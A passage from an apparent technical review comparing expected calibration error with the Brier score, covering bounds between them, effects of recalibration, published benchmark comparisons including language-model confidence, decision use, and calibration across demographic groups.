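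Errors outside the predicted class can be very large. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove that with ten classes, confidence ECE and classwise ECE can both be 0 while the root mean square distance between the list of stated probabilities and the true frequencies is at least 0.94. This can happen if all the stated probabilities are close to 0.1 but each exact list always occurs with the same true class. The case is contrived, but it means no amount of data on confidence alone can rule out serious miscalibration of the whole list.

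### How far apart the two measures can be

Although the measures can disagree about order, each limits the other to some extent. For two classes and exact scores,

ECE² ≤ calibration loss ≤ Brier score, and calibration loss ≤ ECE.

The proofs take one step each:

1. The calibration loss is ECE² plus a variance, and a variance is never negative, so ECE² ≤ calibration loss.
2. No gap is larger than 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger. The average squared gap is therefore at most the average gap, and calibration loss ≤ ECE.
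3. The Brier score is the calibration loss plus the refinement loss. The refinement loss is an average of terms q(1 − q), none of them negative, so calibration loss ≤ Brier score.

For the smiling classifier, the first chain is 0.0064 ≤ 0.008 ≤ 0.186, and the other inequality is 0.008 ≤ 0.08.

ECE is therefore at most the square root of the Brier score. The classifier that gives 0.51 and 0.49 reaches this bound, since its ECE of 0.49 is exactly √0.2401. The bound also limits how extreme a reversal in ranking can be. A classifier with an ECE of 0.40 has a Brier score of at least 0.16. A classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 has an ECE of at most √0.15 ≈ 0.39, so it ranks ahead of the first on both measures.

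A low ECE says much less about the Brier score. The refinement loss is never higher than ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate, so

Brier score ≤ ȳ(1 − ȳ) + ECE.

When the base rate is 0.50, an ECE of 0.01 guarantees only that the Brier score is at most 0.26. A constant forecast of 0.50 scores 0.25, so a classifier can stay within this bound even if it gives every case the same forecast.

#### The bound for binned ECE

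Binned ECE can be higher than the true ECE because of chance, but it still cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same test set. The proof works for any bins:

1. Within a bin, the gap is the average of the differences y − p. The size of an average is at most the average of the sizes, because positive and negative differences can cancel.
2. Weighting the bins by their numbers of cases and adding them up therefore gives at most the average of |y − p| over the whole test set.
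3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average of |y − p| is at most the square root of the average of (y − p)², which is the square root of the Brier score.

Hoessly states the inequality in step 3, along with the special case of a single bin. At the other extreme, putting each of the hundred face images in its own bin gives an ECE of (64 × 0.1 + 16 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5)/100 = 0.308. This is nearly four times the true ECE, but still below √0.186 ≈ 0.431.

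The square root of the Brier score is an upper bound on ECE when both measures use the same probabilities. The bound also holds in two cases where the probabilities differ. With two classes, the Brier score is the same for the positive class and the predicted class, so its square root is an upper bound on both versions of ECE. With more classes, the Brier score summed over all classes is never lower than the Brier score of the confidence, so its square root is also an upper bound on confidence ECE.

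The square root of the Brier score can be smaller than the ECE if the score is averaged over classes. Suppose a ten-class classifier always has a confidence of 1 and is right half of the time, so its confidence ECE is 0.5. Each wrong answer scores 2 on the summed scale, so the summed Brier score is 1 and its square root is above the ECE. The averaged score is 0.1, and its square root is only 0.32. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* uses the averaged formula and describes its square root as an upper bound on the calibration error of the whole list of class probabilities. That bound holds only if the calibration error is also divided by the number of classes.

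Gruber and Buettner claim that the square root of the summed Brier score is an upper limit on the calibration error of the whole list, which limits the classwise error, which limits the confidence error, which limits binned ECE. They are wrong that the classwise error limits the confidence error. In the forty-case counterexample from Silva Filho and colleagues, the classwise error is 0 but the confidence ECE is 0.025. The whole-list error and the root of the summed Brier score still limit the confidence error, because the gap in the predicted class is one component of the gap in the whole list.

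### What recalibration does to each measure

A recalibration map is one-to-one if it never gives two different scores the same new value. Such a map keeps the same cases grouped together by score, so it doesn't change the shares w_k, the observed frequencies q_k, or the refinement loss Σ w_k q_k(1 − q_k). The Brier score therefore changes by exactly as much as the calibration loss.

Between two one-to-one recalibrations of the same classifier, better discrimination therefore cannot explain a reversal. Uneven gaps still can, as versions A and B show. This is no longer true if the map merges scores. The following table applies four maps to the smiling classifier:

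| New values for 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 | ECE | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 (unchanged) | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 (one-to-one) | 0 | 0 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The map in the third row merges the sixty images with scores of 0.50 and 0.90, of which 42 show a smile. It is perfectly calibrated, and if a score of exactly 0.50 counts as "smiling", it labels every image as before, so its accuracy is still 74%. But its Brier score is worse than the original classifier's. The last three rows have the same ECE, although only the second row has a better Brier score than the original.

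Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, prove that merging adds exactly the variance of the calibrated probabilities within the merged groups. Here the variance among the sixty images is 0.02, so the increase is 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, from 0.178 to 0.190. For this reason, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) argues that recalibration should be one-to-one and that preserving accuracy is not enough.

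Remapping a classifier's scores cannot add information that the scores lack. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that is right on 80% of its answers and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Lowering every confidence to 0.8 reduces the ECE from 0.1 to 0 but the Brier score only from 0.17 to 0.16. If the model confuses minutes with hours in every wrong answer, a checker that reads the answers could remove the remaining 0.16.

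#### Measuring the improvement without bins

A one-to-one recalibration map leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so the difference between the Brier scores before and after recalibration is an unbiased estimate of the improvement in calibration, and it requires no bins. Gruber and Buettner compared this approach with common calibration estimates on image classifiers, using test sets of different sizes. With fewer test cases, the common estimates tended to show a smaller improvement, and in some settings they wrongly indicated that recalibration had made calibration worse. This is probably because noise adds more to these estimates after recalibration, when the true calibration gaps are small.

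Their plots use the square root of the Brier score, which was stable across sizes, but the exact equality holds only without the root. For the smiling classifier, one-to-one recalibration reduces the root of the Brier score by 0.009, from 0.431 to 0.422, while the root of the calibration loss falls from 0.089 to 0.

The difference between the two Brier scores is also more precise than either score alone, because both scores come from the same cases. On a hundred images like these, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, but the improvement of 0.008 has a standard error of about 0.007. A hundred images are still too few to establish the improvement.

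With more than two classes, temperature scaling is one-to-one on the whole list of probabilities but not on the confidence. The lists (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) both have a confidence of 0.60, but a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.52 for the first and 0.46 for the second. The equality therefore holds for the Brier score of the whole list but can fail for the Brier score of the confidence alone.

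#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression merges scores wherever the observed frequency would otherwise fall as the score rises. Dey and colleagues give an example with three equally common scores, which also works with yes-or-no outcomes. The scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the observed frequencies are 0, 1 and 0.5. Because the frequency drops from 1 to 0.5 over the last two scores, isotonic regression gives both of them 0.75.

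| | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The calibration loss falls by 0.167, but merging raises the refinement loss by 1/24 ≈ 0.042, so the Brier score improves by only 0.125. A map that could reverse the order of the last two scores would avoid the increase in refinement loss.

In the same example, using isotonic regression to measure calibration loss would underestimate it. The Brier score would improve by 0.125, but the true loss is 0.167. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns that if the true frequencies sometimes fall as the score rises, the method counts part of the miscalibration as a lack of discrimination.

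Isotonic regression can never make the Brier score worse on the data used to fit it. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) explains that the method finds the non-decreasing map with the smallest squared error, and that leaving every score unchanged is one of the possible maps. On new data, the Brier score can rise even while the ECE falls if a chance dip in the held-out frequencies led the method to merge two scores whose true outcome frequencies differ.

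## What do published comparisons show, and which measure should decide?

In published comparisons, ECE and the Brier score rank most pairs of models in the same order. When they clearly disagree, it is usually because the model with the worse ECE discriminates better. So the Brier score, or another proper score that reflects how much each kind of error matters, is the better way to choose between models. Calibration figures help with other decisions, such as whether to recalibrate a model or whether its users can take its probabilities at face value.

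### Image classifiers in 2022 and 2023

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, computed 102 measurements for each of 117,702 trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection of small image classifiers. The networks cover 39,234 designs, each trained separately on three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and a shrunken version of ImageNet with 120 classes. Most of the measurements were versions of binned calibration error with between 5 and 500 bins. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

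ECE ranked the networks much as most other measures did, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score. This may be partly because, among CIFAR-10 networks with over 90% accuracy, the more accurate ones also tended to have a lower ECE. The clearest exception was classwise ECE with equal-mass bins, which correlated negatively with the other measures on the ImageNet photographs. Tao and colleagues concluded that this measure may be unreliable. But the disagreement is weak evidence of that, because a measure that covers all 120 classes can correctly give different results from one that covers only the predicted class.

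A design's ECE rank on the CIFAR-10 photographs had little relation to its rank on CIFAR-100 and none to its rank on ImageNet. Among the thousand most accurate designs, ECE ranks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were negatively correlated.

Temperature scaling also changed the rankings. On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE before scaling had almost no correlation with its ECE afterward. The number of bins mattered much more after scaling, when using 100 bins doubled the ECE and using 500 multiplied it by five. Noise probably explains most of this effect. The noise floor grows with the square root of the number of bins, so going from 100 to 500 should raise it by a factor of 2.2, close to the observed 2.5. Rankings with 500 bins were almost unrelated to rankings with 100.

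Tao and colleagues also noticed that the network with the lowest ECE may have poor accuracy, so they combined the two measures in a "harmonic calibration score", the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE. This score still does not measure how well the probabilities separate cases on the same side of the decision threshold. On the hundred face images, the recalibrated scores (0.20, 0.50 and 0.80) and the merged scores (0.20, 0.70 and 0.70) both have an accuracy of 74% and an ECE of 0. Both sets therefore have a harmonic score of 0.85, but their Brier scores are 0.178 and 0.190 respectively.

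A year earlier, Gruber and Buettner showed in tests that common calibration estimates inaccurately measure the benefit of recalibration. They also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov form of calibration error. Its values were steady across test-set sizes, but it also measured the improvement inaccurately.

The mistake can be large, because noise adds more to ECE when the gaps are small. Suppose a classifier gives probabilities near 0.9, has a gap of 0.05 in every bin, and is tested on 1,000 cases with fifteen equal-mass bins. If recalibration removes the gaps, the expected ECE falls from 0.053 to 0.029. The measured improvement is 0.024, about half the true improvement of 0.05.

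### Confidence in language models' answers

More recent comparisons often concern language models, where a confidence method gives each answer a probability of being correct. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten such methods on eleven language models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four question sets. The Kendall correlation between ECE and the Brier score averaged 0.64. If we ignore ties, this means the two measures put about 82% of pairs in the same order.

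One of the question sets, PopQA, asks about facts of varying obscurity. These are the averages over all the language models for four of the methods:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score (computed from the model's attention patterns) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| P(IK) (a classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| SAPLMA (a classifier that reads the internal state after the answer) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
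| Verbalized confidence (the model states a number) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the first three methods in opposite orders. Because calibration loss lies between ECE² and ECE, SAPLMA's refinement loss is at most 0.15 − 0.14² ≈ 0.13, while the attention score's is at least 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the published averages are exact, SAPLMA's better Brier score must therefore come from better discrimination. On SciQ, a set of science questions, SAPLMA's lead in AUROC was smaller (0.75 against 0.55), and the attention score had the better ECE and Brier score.

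Both measures can fail to detect that a method's confidence is useless for choosing between several answers to the same question. P(IK) is computed from the question alone, so it gives every answer to that question the same confidence. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that bases its confidence on the exact difficulty of each question and ignores the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

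Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a complete reversal. They tested five small Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics problems. They compared three confidence signals on the same 842 test questions: a confidence label the model stated in words, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state before it answered, and the agreement among ten sampled answers.

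| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration loss | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Discrimination is again the cause. Agreement among samples has 0.006 more calibration loss than stated confidence, but 0.032 more resolution. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate of 28% correct answers. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 0.50 after recalibration.

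The ECE ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. With 842 questions and ten to fifteen bins, chance alone would give a calibrated signal an ECE of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the two signals with the lowest ECE are hard to tell apart. On a larger but unmatched set of questions, all three signals had an ECE between 0.036 and 0.043, and the difference between the best and worst was not distinguishable from zero.

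The measures tend to agree when one method is much better than another. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tests whether language models can judge if one thing directly causes another. For the smaller models, the best confidence method beat verbalized confidence by about 0.21 on ECE and 0.23 on the Brier score. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but with only six datasets, none could have been. The smallest possible p-value in the test was 2/64 ≈ 0.031, and the correction for six comparisons multiplies this by six, to 0.19.

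When the comparison is between different language models, accuracy alone can change the ECE. Yang and colleagues extend their constant-confidence example to models whose confidence varies. If a model is overconfident in every bin,

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀),

where a is its accuracy and μ₁ and μ₀ are its mean confidence on right and wrong answers. Suppose two models both average 0.90 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 0.26 and 0.17. The second model is not any better at expressing doubt about its wrong answers. It simply has fewer of them.

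### The argument for proper scores alone

Ferrer and Ramos argue against using calibration measures to choose between classifiers or to decide whether one is good enough to use. Researchers who report ECE usually add accuracy, because a useless constant forecast can have a good ECE. But if one classifier has the better ECE and the other has the better accuracy, the two numbers give no way to choose. A proper score provides one, because it measures the average loss from decisions made with the probabilities. In their view, a calibration measure is a development tool, like the learning curves that show whether a model has overfitted. Developers can use it to decide whether to add a recalibration step, but after that only the proper score matters.

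For this purpose they recommend calibration loss, which they measure as Siegert does, by the improvement in the score after recalibration, but with cross-validation.

Their experiments on real data use the logarithmic score, divided by the score of a forecast that always states the base rates. On CIFAR-10, they compared a small network after recalibration with a larger one as trained:

| | Confidence ECE | Error rate | Normalized logarithmic score |
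|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, recalibrated | 0.008 | 7.5% | 0.101 |
| RepVGG-A2, as trained | 0.032 | 4.8% | 0.092 |

Miscalibration accounts for about 20% of the larger network's Brier score, but its probabilities are still the better ones. Recalibrating it lowers the score further, to 0.074. In a simulation, an overconfident classifier likewise had a better Brier score than a calibrated classifier with a harder task.

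Ferrer and Ramos also found that ECE can understate a serious problem. One system judged whether two voice recordings came from the same Australian speaker, which was true of about 2% of the pairs. Its normalized score was 1.97, nearly twice as bad as always stating the base rate, and recalibration lowered it to 0.008. Yet its confidence ECE was only 0.018. The ECE for the positive class was 0.086, about four times the base rate of 0.02.

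Another of their results is better evidence for keeping ECE as a check. On CIFAR-100, recalibration improved RepVGG-A2's score by only 0.8%, which they read as a sign of good calibration. But its confidence ECE was 0.056 before recalibration and still 0.050 afterwards, while a perfectly calibrated model would get only about 0.01 by chance on 10,000 test images. Their recalibration method, which uses one multiplier and one shift per class, therefore could not remove a real gap between confidence and accuracy. They acknowledge that a method that doesn't suit the problem underestimates calibration loss.

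Their simulations include clearer failures of this kind. Temperature scaling missed most of the miscalibration in a ten-class problem where the classifier assumed the wrong base rates. On a two-class problem with 400 cases, histogram binning made calibrated probabilities worse under cross-validation, so the estimated calibration loss was negative. Fitting the same method to the test cases indicated miscalibration that did not exist.

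A more moderate position is that each measure has its own use. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) criticizes ECE for ignoring discrimination but accepts it for diagnosing miscalibration in particular bins.

### When people act on the stated number

Reporting calibration can be useful even if nobody can change the classifier, because users can change how they respond to it. Someone who learns that a score of 0.90 for "smiling" means an 80% chance can act on that knowledge. Ferrer and Ramos say that reporting calibration has no practical role then, but they overlook what users can do with it.

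Under Gopalan and Hu's guarantee, taking the scores at face value adds at most twice the ECE to the loss from the best use of the same scores. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the extra loss is at most the ECE itself when users choose between two actions with a fixed threshold. (As before, the losses from a false positive and a missed positive add up to 1.) For the smiling classifier, this limit is 0.08 per image, and the largest actual extra loss is 0.04, for thresholds just above 0.10 or just below 0.90. But these limits compare two uses of one classifier, so they can't show which of two classifiers to prefer.

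The guarantee also requires the true ECE, which generally cannot be estimated reliably from test data. Rossellini and colleagues call a calibration measure testable if a finite sample can reliably estimate it, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable, but it is testable only for classifiers that output a limited number of distinct scores. Rossellini and colleagues prove that any method guaranteed to produce a low ECE on every kind of data must produce such a classifier most of the time. Platt scaling has no such guarantee because its output varies continuously.

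Distance from calibration has the opposite weakness. It is the smallest average change in scores that would make a classifier perfectly calibrated, and it can be estimated well from a sample. But suppose 75% of cases are positive, and a classifier gives 0.749 to every positive case and 0.751 to every negative one. Changing every score to 0.75 would make it perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001. Yet a user who acts on scores of 0.75 or above would act on all the negative cases and none of the positive ones, at an average loss of 0.375. Acting only on scores below 0.75 would reduce the loss to 0.

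Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error as a compromise. For every interval of scores, one adds up the differences between outcomes and scores, divides the total by the number of cases in the whole test set, and takes the absolute value. The error is the largest of these values. On a test set, this is the Kuiper form of the cumulative measure that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used, so it is 0.04 for the smiling classifier.

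The extra loss compared with any rule that acts above some cutoff is at most twice this value. Considering only such rules is reasonable because nobody carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The estimate's error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, but the proven bound is loose, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 200,000 cases. Isotonic regression drives cutoff calibration error towards zero as the data grow, while Platt scaling can leave some error even with unlimited data.

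Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that no measure can be testable and also protect every user who takes the exact score at face value. They object that Rossellini and colleagues' restriction leaves out overconfidence and underconfidence. That objection seems mistaken, because the map that corrects overconfidence is increasing, and the smiling classifier's cutoff error comes entirely from overconfidence. The restriction instead leaves out cases where the observed frequency falls as the score rises.

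Bairaktari and colleagues propose that users round each score down to a multiple of 1/m before acting on it. Twice the ECE of the rounded scores then limits the users' loss for any decision, and they can estimate this limit from a sample. The best m is about the cube root of the number of test cases, so with 1,000 cases m would be about 10 and a user would round 0.37 down to 0.3. Ordinary binned ECE uses the mean score in each bin instead of the number the user acts on. Bairaktari and colleagues also introduce a measure with softer bins, whose estimates improve faster as data accumulate. A calibration figure can therefore support decisions, provided it matches how people will use the scores.

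*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates language models as forecasters of real events, argues that a forecaster with a lower ECE but a worse Brier score can lead to better decisions when risk matters. In its example, one forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is almost always right. Another says 2/3 for three quarters of the events and 0 for the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. If the first is wrong 1% of the time, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.01, while the second has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.167. A gambler who bets everything on each of the first forecaster's predictions will eventually lose it all, despite that forecaster's better Brier score.

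The example is a good reason not to rely on the Brier score when a single mistake can be ruinous, but a weaker reason to rely on ECE. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it gives the first forecaster an infinite loss and the second a loss of 0.48. The second forecaster's ECE is only 0.01 lower than the first's, and a constant forecast of 0.50 would score just as well on ECE as the second forecaster.

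Calibration also helps only if the decision-maker uses the stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions. The language models' ECE and Brier scores stayed about the same, but the models failed to abstain when their stated confidence implied that abstaining had a better expected score than answering.

### When a probability must mean the same thing everywhere

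An organization may need a score of 0.70 to mean the same thing at every site, for every product or with every type of input. This is a good reason to measure calibration, but an overall ECE does not test whether the score's meaning is consistent. Suppose a model gives every patient at two hospitals a risk of 0.70, and the true rates are 60% at one hospital and 80% at the other. If the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, the overall ECE is 0, even though the ECE at each hospital is 0.10.

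The overall Brier score of 0.21 does not reveal the problem either. Recalibrating separately at each hospital would lower it by 0.01, the average squared gap, to 0.20. The organization needs a calibration figure for each setting, whichever measure it uses.

A good result in one setting is also poor evidence of a good result in another. Tao and colleagues' rankings changed completely between sets of photographs. For language models, results can depend even on the wording of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points and a right one gained one. The rank correlations between pairs of these measures were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of cases, but passed on about a quarter of those questions.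 A calibration figure for stated confidence therefore applies only to the wording that produced it.

### When the classifier will be recalibrated later

If recalibration is planned, the current ECE is a poor guide to the final result, because recalibration will remove much of the error it measures. An experiment by Ferrer and Ramos shows how misleading ECE can be. They had GPT-2, an early language model, classify 1,821 sentences as positive or negative, once with no examples in the prompt and once with four.

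| | ECE as trained | Score as trained | ECE after recalibration | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.273 | 0.917 | 0.015 | 0.495 |
| Four examples | 0.348 | 1.073 | 0.022 | 0.404 |

The scores are normalized logarithmic scores, so lower is better. Before recalibration, the version without examples was better on both measures. Afterwards, the version with four examples had a clearly better score, because it separated the sentences better. The version without examples still had a slightly lower ECE, but both ECEs were within the range that chance could produce.

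Planning to recalibrate is therefore a reason to compare the classifiers' proper scores after recalibration. Measuring calibration still helps the developer decide whether to recalibrate, and monitoring it afterwards can show whether the correction still works on new data. This monitoring is necessary because calibration can fail on new data, as it did for Eniolade's kidney classifiers at a second hospital.

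### Comparing two models step by step

Suppose two models have scored the same 4,000 new face images for "smiling", and half of the people are smiling. Model A is the overconfident classifier with scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. Model B gives 0.25 to half the images and 0.75 to the other half, and both of its scores are calibrated. The following procedure compares them.

1. Compute each model's Brier score on all the images.
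2. Divide the images into five parts. For each part, fit a recalibration map on the other four and apply it to the part left out, so that no image influences its own correction. Platt scaling is a reasonable default because it can correct a wrong base rate.
3. Compute the Brier scores again. The drop from the first score to the second is the estimated calibration loss, and a small negative value means that recalibration has nothing useful to correct.
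4. Draw 4,000 images at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores for each image together, and recompute the difference between the models. Repeat this at least a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.
5. Report ECE with the number and type of bins and the probability it uses, along with the signed gaps.
6. Compute the average loss at the thresholds that users will apply.

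In step 4, Ferrer and Ramos recommend refitting the recalibration map for each resample, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the map. All copies of an image must go into the same part, or the map will be tested on images used to fit it.

The two models' results would be about as follows. The intervals assume a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors on individual images.

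| | Model A | Model B | A minus B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score as trained | 0.186 | 0.1875 | −0.0015 (−0.0095 to 0.0065) |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.178 | 0.1875 | −0.0095 (−0.016 to −0.003) |
| Estimated calibration loss | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| ECE, positive class, 15 equal-width bins | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

As trained, the models' Brier scores are too close to separate them, although B has a much better ECE. After recalibration, A is better. Pairing matters here because the second interval would just reach zero if each model had been tested on a different set of 4,000 images. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses paired bootstrap intervals to compare two confidence signals on the same answers, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap to compare models on identical cases. The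 second paper reports smoothed ECE instead of binned ECE.

Bootstrap intervals are less suitable for ECE. Resampling adds chance variation to that already in the test set, so a calibrated model's ECE is on average about 1.4 times as high in the resamples as in the original data. Simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities is a better way to judge whether model B's ECE of 0.01 is more than noise. The simulated ECEs would average about 0.008, so noise could explain model B's result.

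The last step can change the decision. With losses of t for a false positive and 1 − t for a missed smile, the average losses per image are:

| Threshold t | A as trained | A recalibrated | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.125 |
| 0.85 | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

At a threshold of 0.70, A is better with or without recalibration. At 0.85, A as trained is the worst choice, because its users act on images scored 0.90, only 80% of which show a smile. Recalibrating A removes that loss and makes it equal to B. At 0.50, B has a slight advantage, but 4,000 images are too few to establish a difference of 0.005. A team that knows its threshold should choose the model that does best in the matching row of this table, and a team that expects a wide range of thresholds should use A after recalibrating it.

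## How can calibration be compared fairly between demographic groups?

Even when a classifier scores well overall, the same predicted probability can correspond to different outcome rates for women and men. Comparing each group's ECE or Brier score is not enough to detect this, because ECE also depends on the number of test cases and the Brier score also depends on the base rate. A fair comparison uses each group's signed calibration gaps, with a margin of error that accounts for the group's size.

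### Group calibration and multicalibration

Group calibration is calibration that holds separately within each group. With G for the group, it requires

P(Y=1 | f(X)=p, G=g) = p

for every group g and every probability p that the classifier gives to members of that group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, explain its importance with risk scores for criminal defendants. If the same score meant different reoffending rates for black and white defendants, judges would have a reason to consider race when reading it.

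*Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) gives a weaker definition. It requires only that cases with the same score have the same frequency of positives in every group, even if that frequency differs from the score. A classifier can meet this definition when only 70% of the cases it scores 0.90 are positive, as long as this is true in every group. Such a classifier isn't calibrated, but applying the same recalibration map to every group would fix it.

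Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group of a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. The choice of collection matters because calibration in large groups doesn't carry over to their intersections. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.50 for "smiling" to everyone in four groups of equal size:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
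|---|---|---|
| Women actually smiling | 30% | 70% |
| Men actually smiling | 70% | 30% |

Half of the women, half of the men and half of each age band are smiling. The classifier is therefore multicalibrated for gender and age separately, but it is off by 0.20 in all four combinations of gender and age band.

### Ways to summarize the groups

Most studies compute ECE, the Brier score or a cumulative calibration error for each group and reduce the results to one number. Some report the largest value. Others report the difference between two groups. *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), for example, compares ECE on images of men and of women this way, separately for each object. With more than two groups, studies commonly report the mean across groups and a measure of spread. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) reports three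 measures of spread: the average absolute deviation from the mean, the largest deviation and the standard deviation.

A smaller spread in calibration error between groups is not always an improvement. Salvador and colleagues tested systems for face verification, which decide whether two images show the same person, on four ethnic groups. One method, PASS, removes information about ethnicity from the system's internal description of a face. For one of the networks, it reduced the average absolute deviation in calibration error from 2.9 to 2.4 percentage points. But the error was practically unchanged in the worst-calibrated group and rose in the other three, so the spread shrank mainly because calibration worsened for the better-served groups. Reports should therefore give each group's calibration error alongside the spread.

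### Pooled figures can cancel errors between groups

Recalibration gave the smiling classifier scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, with an ECE of 0 on the hundred images. Suppose that fifty of the images show older people and fifty show younger people:

| Score | Older people smiling | Younger people smiling | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6 of 20 (0.30) | 2 of 20 (0.10) | 8 of 40 (0.20) |
| 0.50 | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
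| 0.80 | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 18 of 20 (0.90) | 32 of 40 (0.80) |

At a score of 0.80, the observed rate is 70% for older people and 90% for younger people, so the gaps are −0.10 and +0.10. At 0.20, the signs are reversed. The classifier is therefore overconfident about older people and underconfident about younger people, but the pooled ECE is 0 because the errors cancel at every score. Each group's own ECE is 0.08, so the difference between them is also 0. A study that reported only the pooled ECE and this difference would miss the errors in both groups.

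Pooling can lower ECE but never raise it above the average of the groups, provided that all the groups use the same bins. Dividing each bin by group is a way of splitting it, which can raise the ECE but not lower it, so

pooled ECE ≤ Σ_g (n_g/n) · ECE_g,

where n_g is the number of cases in group g. The two sides are equal if, in every bin, no two groups have gaps of opposite sign. The inequality can fail if each group has its own equal-mass bins, because gaps may then cancel inside a group's bins but not inside the pooled ones.

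The pooled Brier score has one term per case, so it equals the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. In the example, the score is 0.226 for older people, 0.130 for younger people and 0.178 for everyone. But pooling changes how the score divides into calibration loss and refinement loss. Within each group, the calibration loss is 0.008, and the refinement losses are 0.218 and 0.122, which average 0.170. For everyone together, the calibration loss is 0 and the refinement loss is 0.178. The groups' miscalibration is still in the pooled score, but it is counted as refinement loss, a failure to tell cases apart.

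Large differences of this kind occur in practice. The face verification system that Salvador and colleagues tested with and without PASS had a pooled calibration error of 0.8 percentage points after ordinary recalibration but before any correction for ethnicity. Calibration errors within the four groups ranged from 1.5 to 12.1 percentage points.

#### Age and other continuous variables

Age has no natural groups, and within a wide age band, overconfidence at some ages can cancel out underconfidence at others. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, instead compare average confidence with accuracy at each value of a variable such as age. The average absolute difference, called the variable-based calibration error, resembles ECE but groups cases by that variable instead of by score.

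A network trained to detect cardiovascular disease and recalibrated with Platt scaling had an ECE of only 0.74% on 15,000 test patients, but its calibration error by age was 2.04%. It was underconfident by five percentage points or more for some younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. In a second experiment, a network predicted whether people in census records earned over $50,000. After recalibration, its calibration error by age still averaged 9.6% and reached 23% at the worst age.

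Ordinary recalibration can't remove such errors because it adjusts all cases with the same score identically. Kelly and Smyth split the cases by age with a decision tree and recalibrated each part separately, which reduced both kinds of error.

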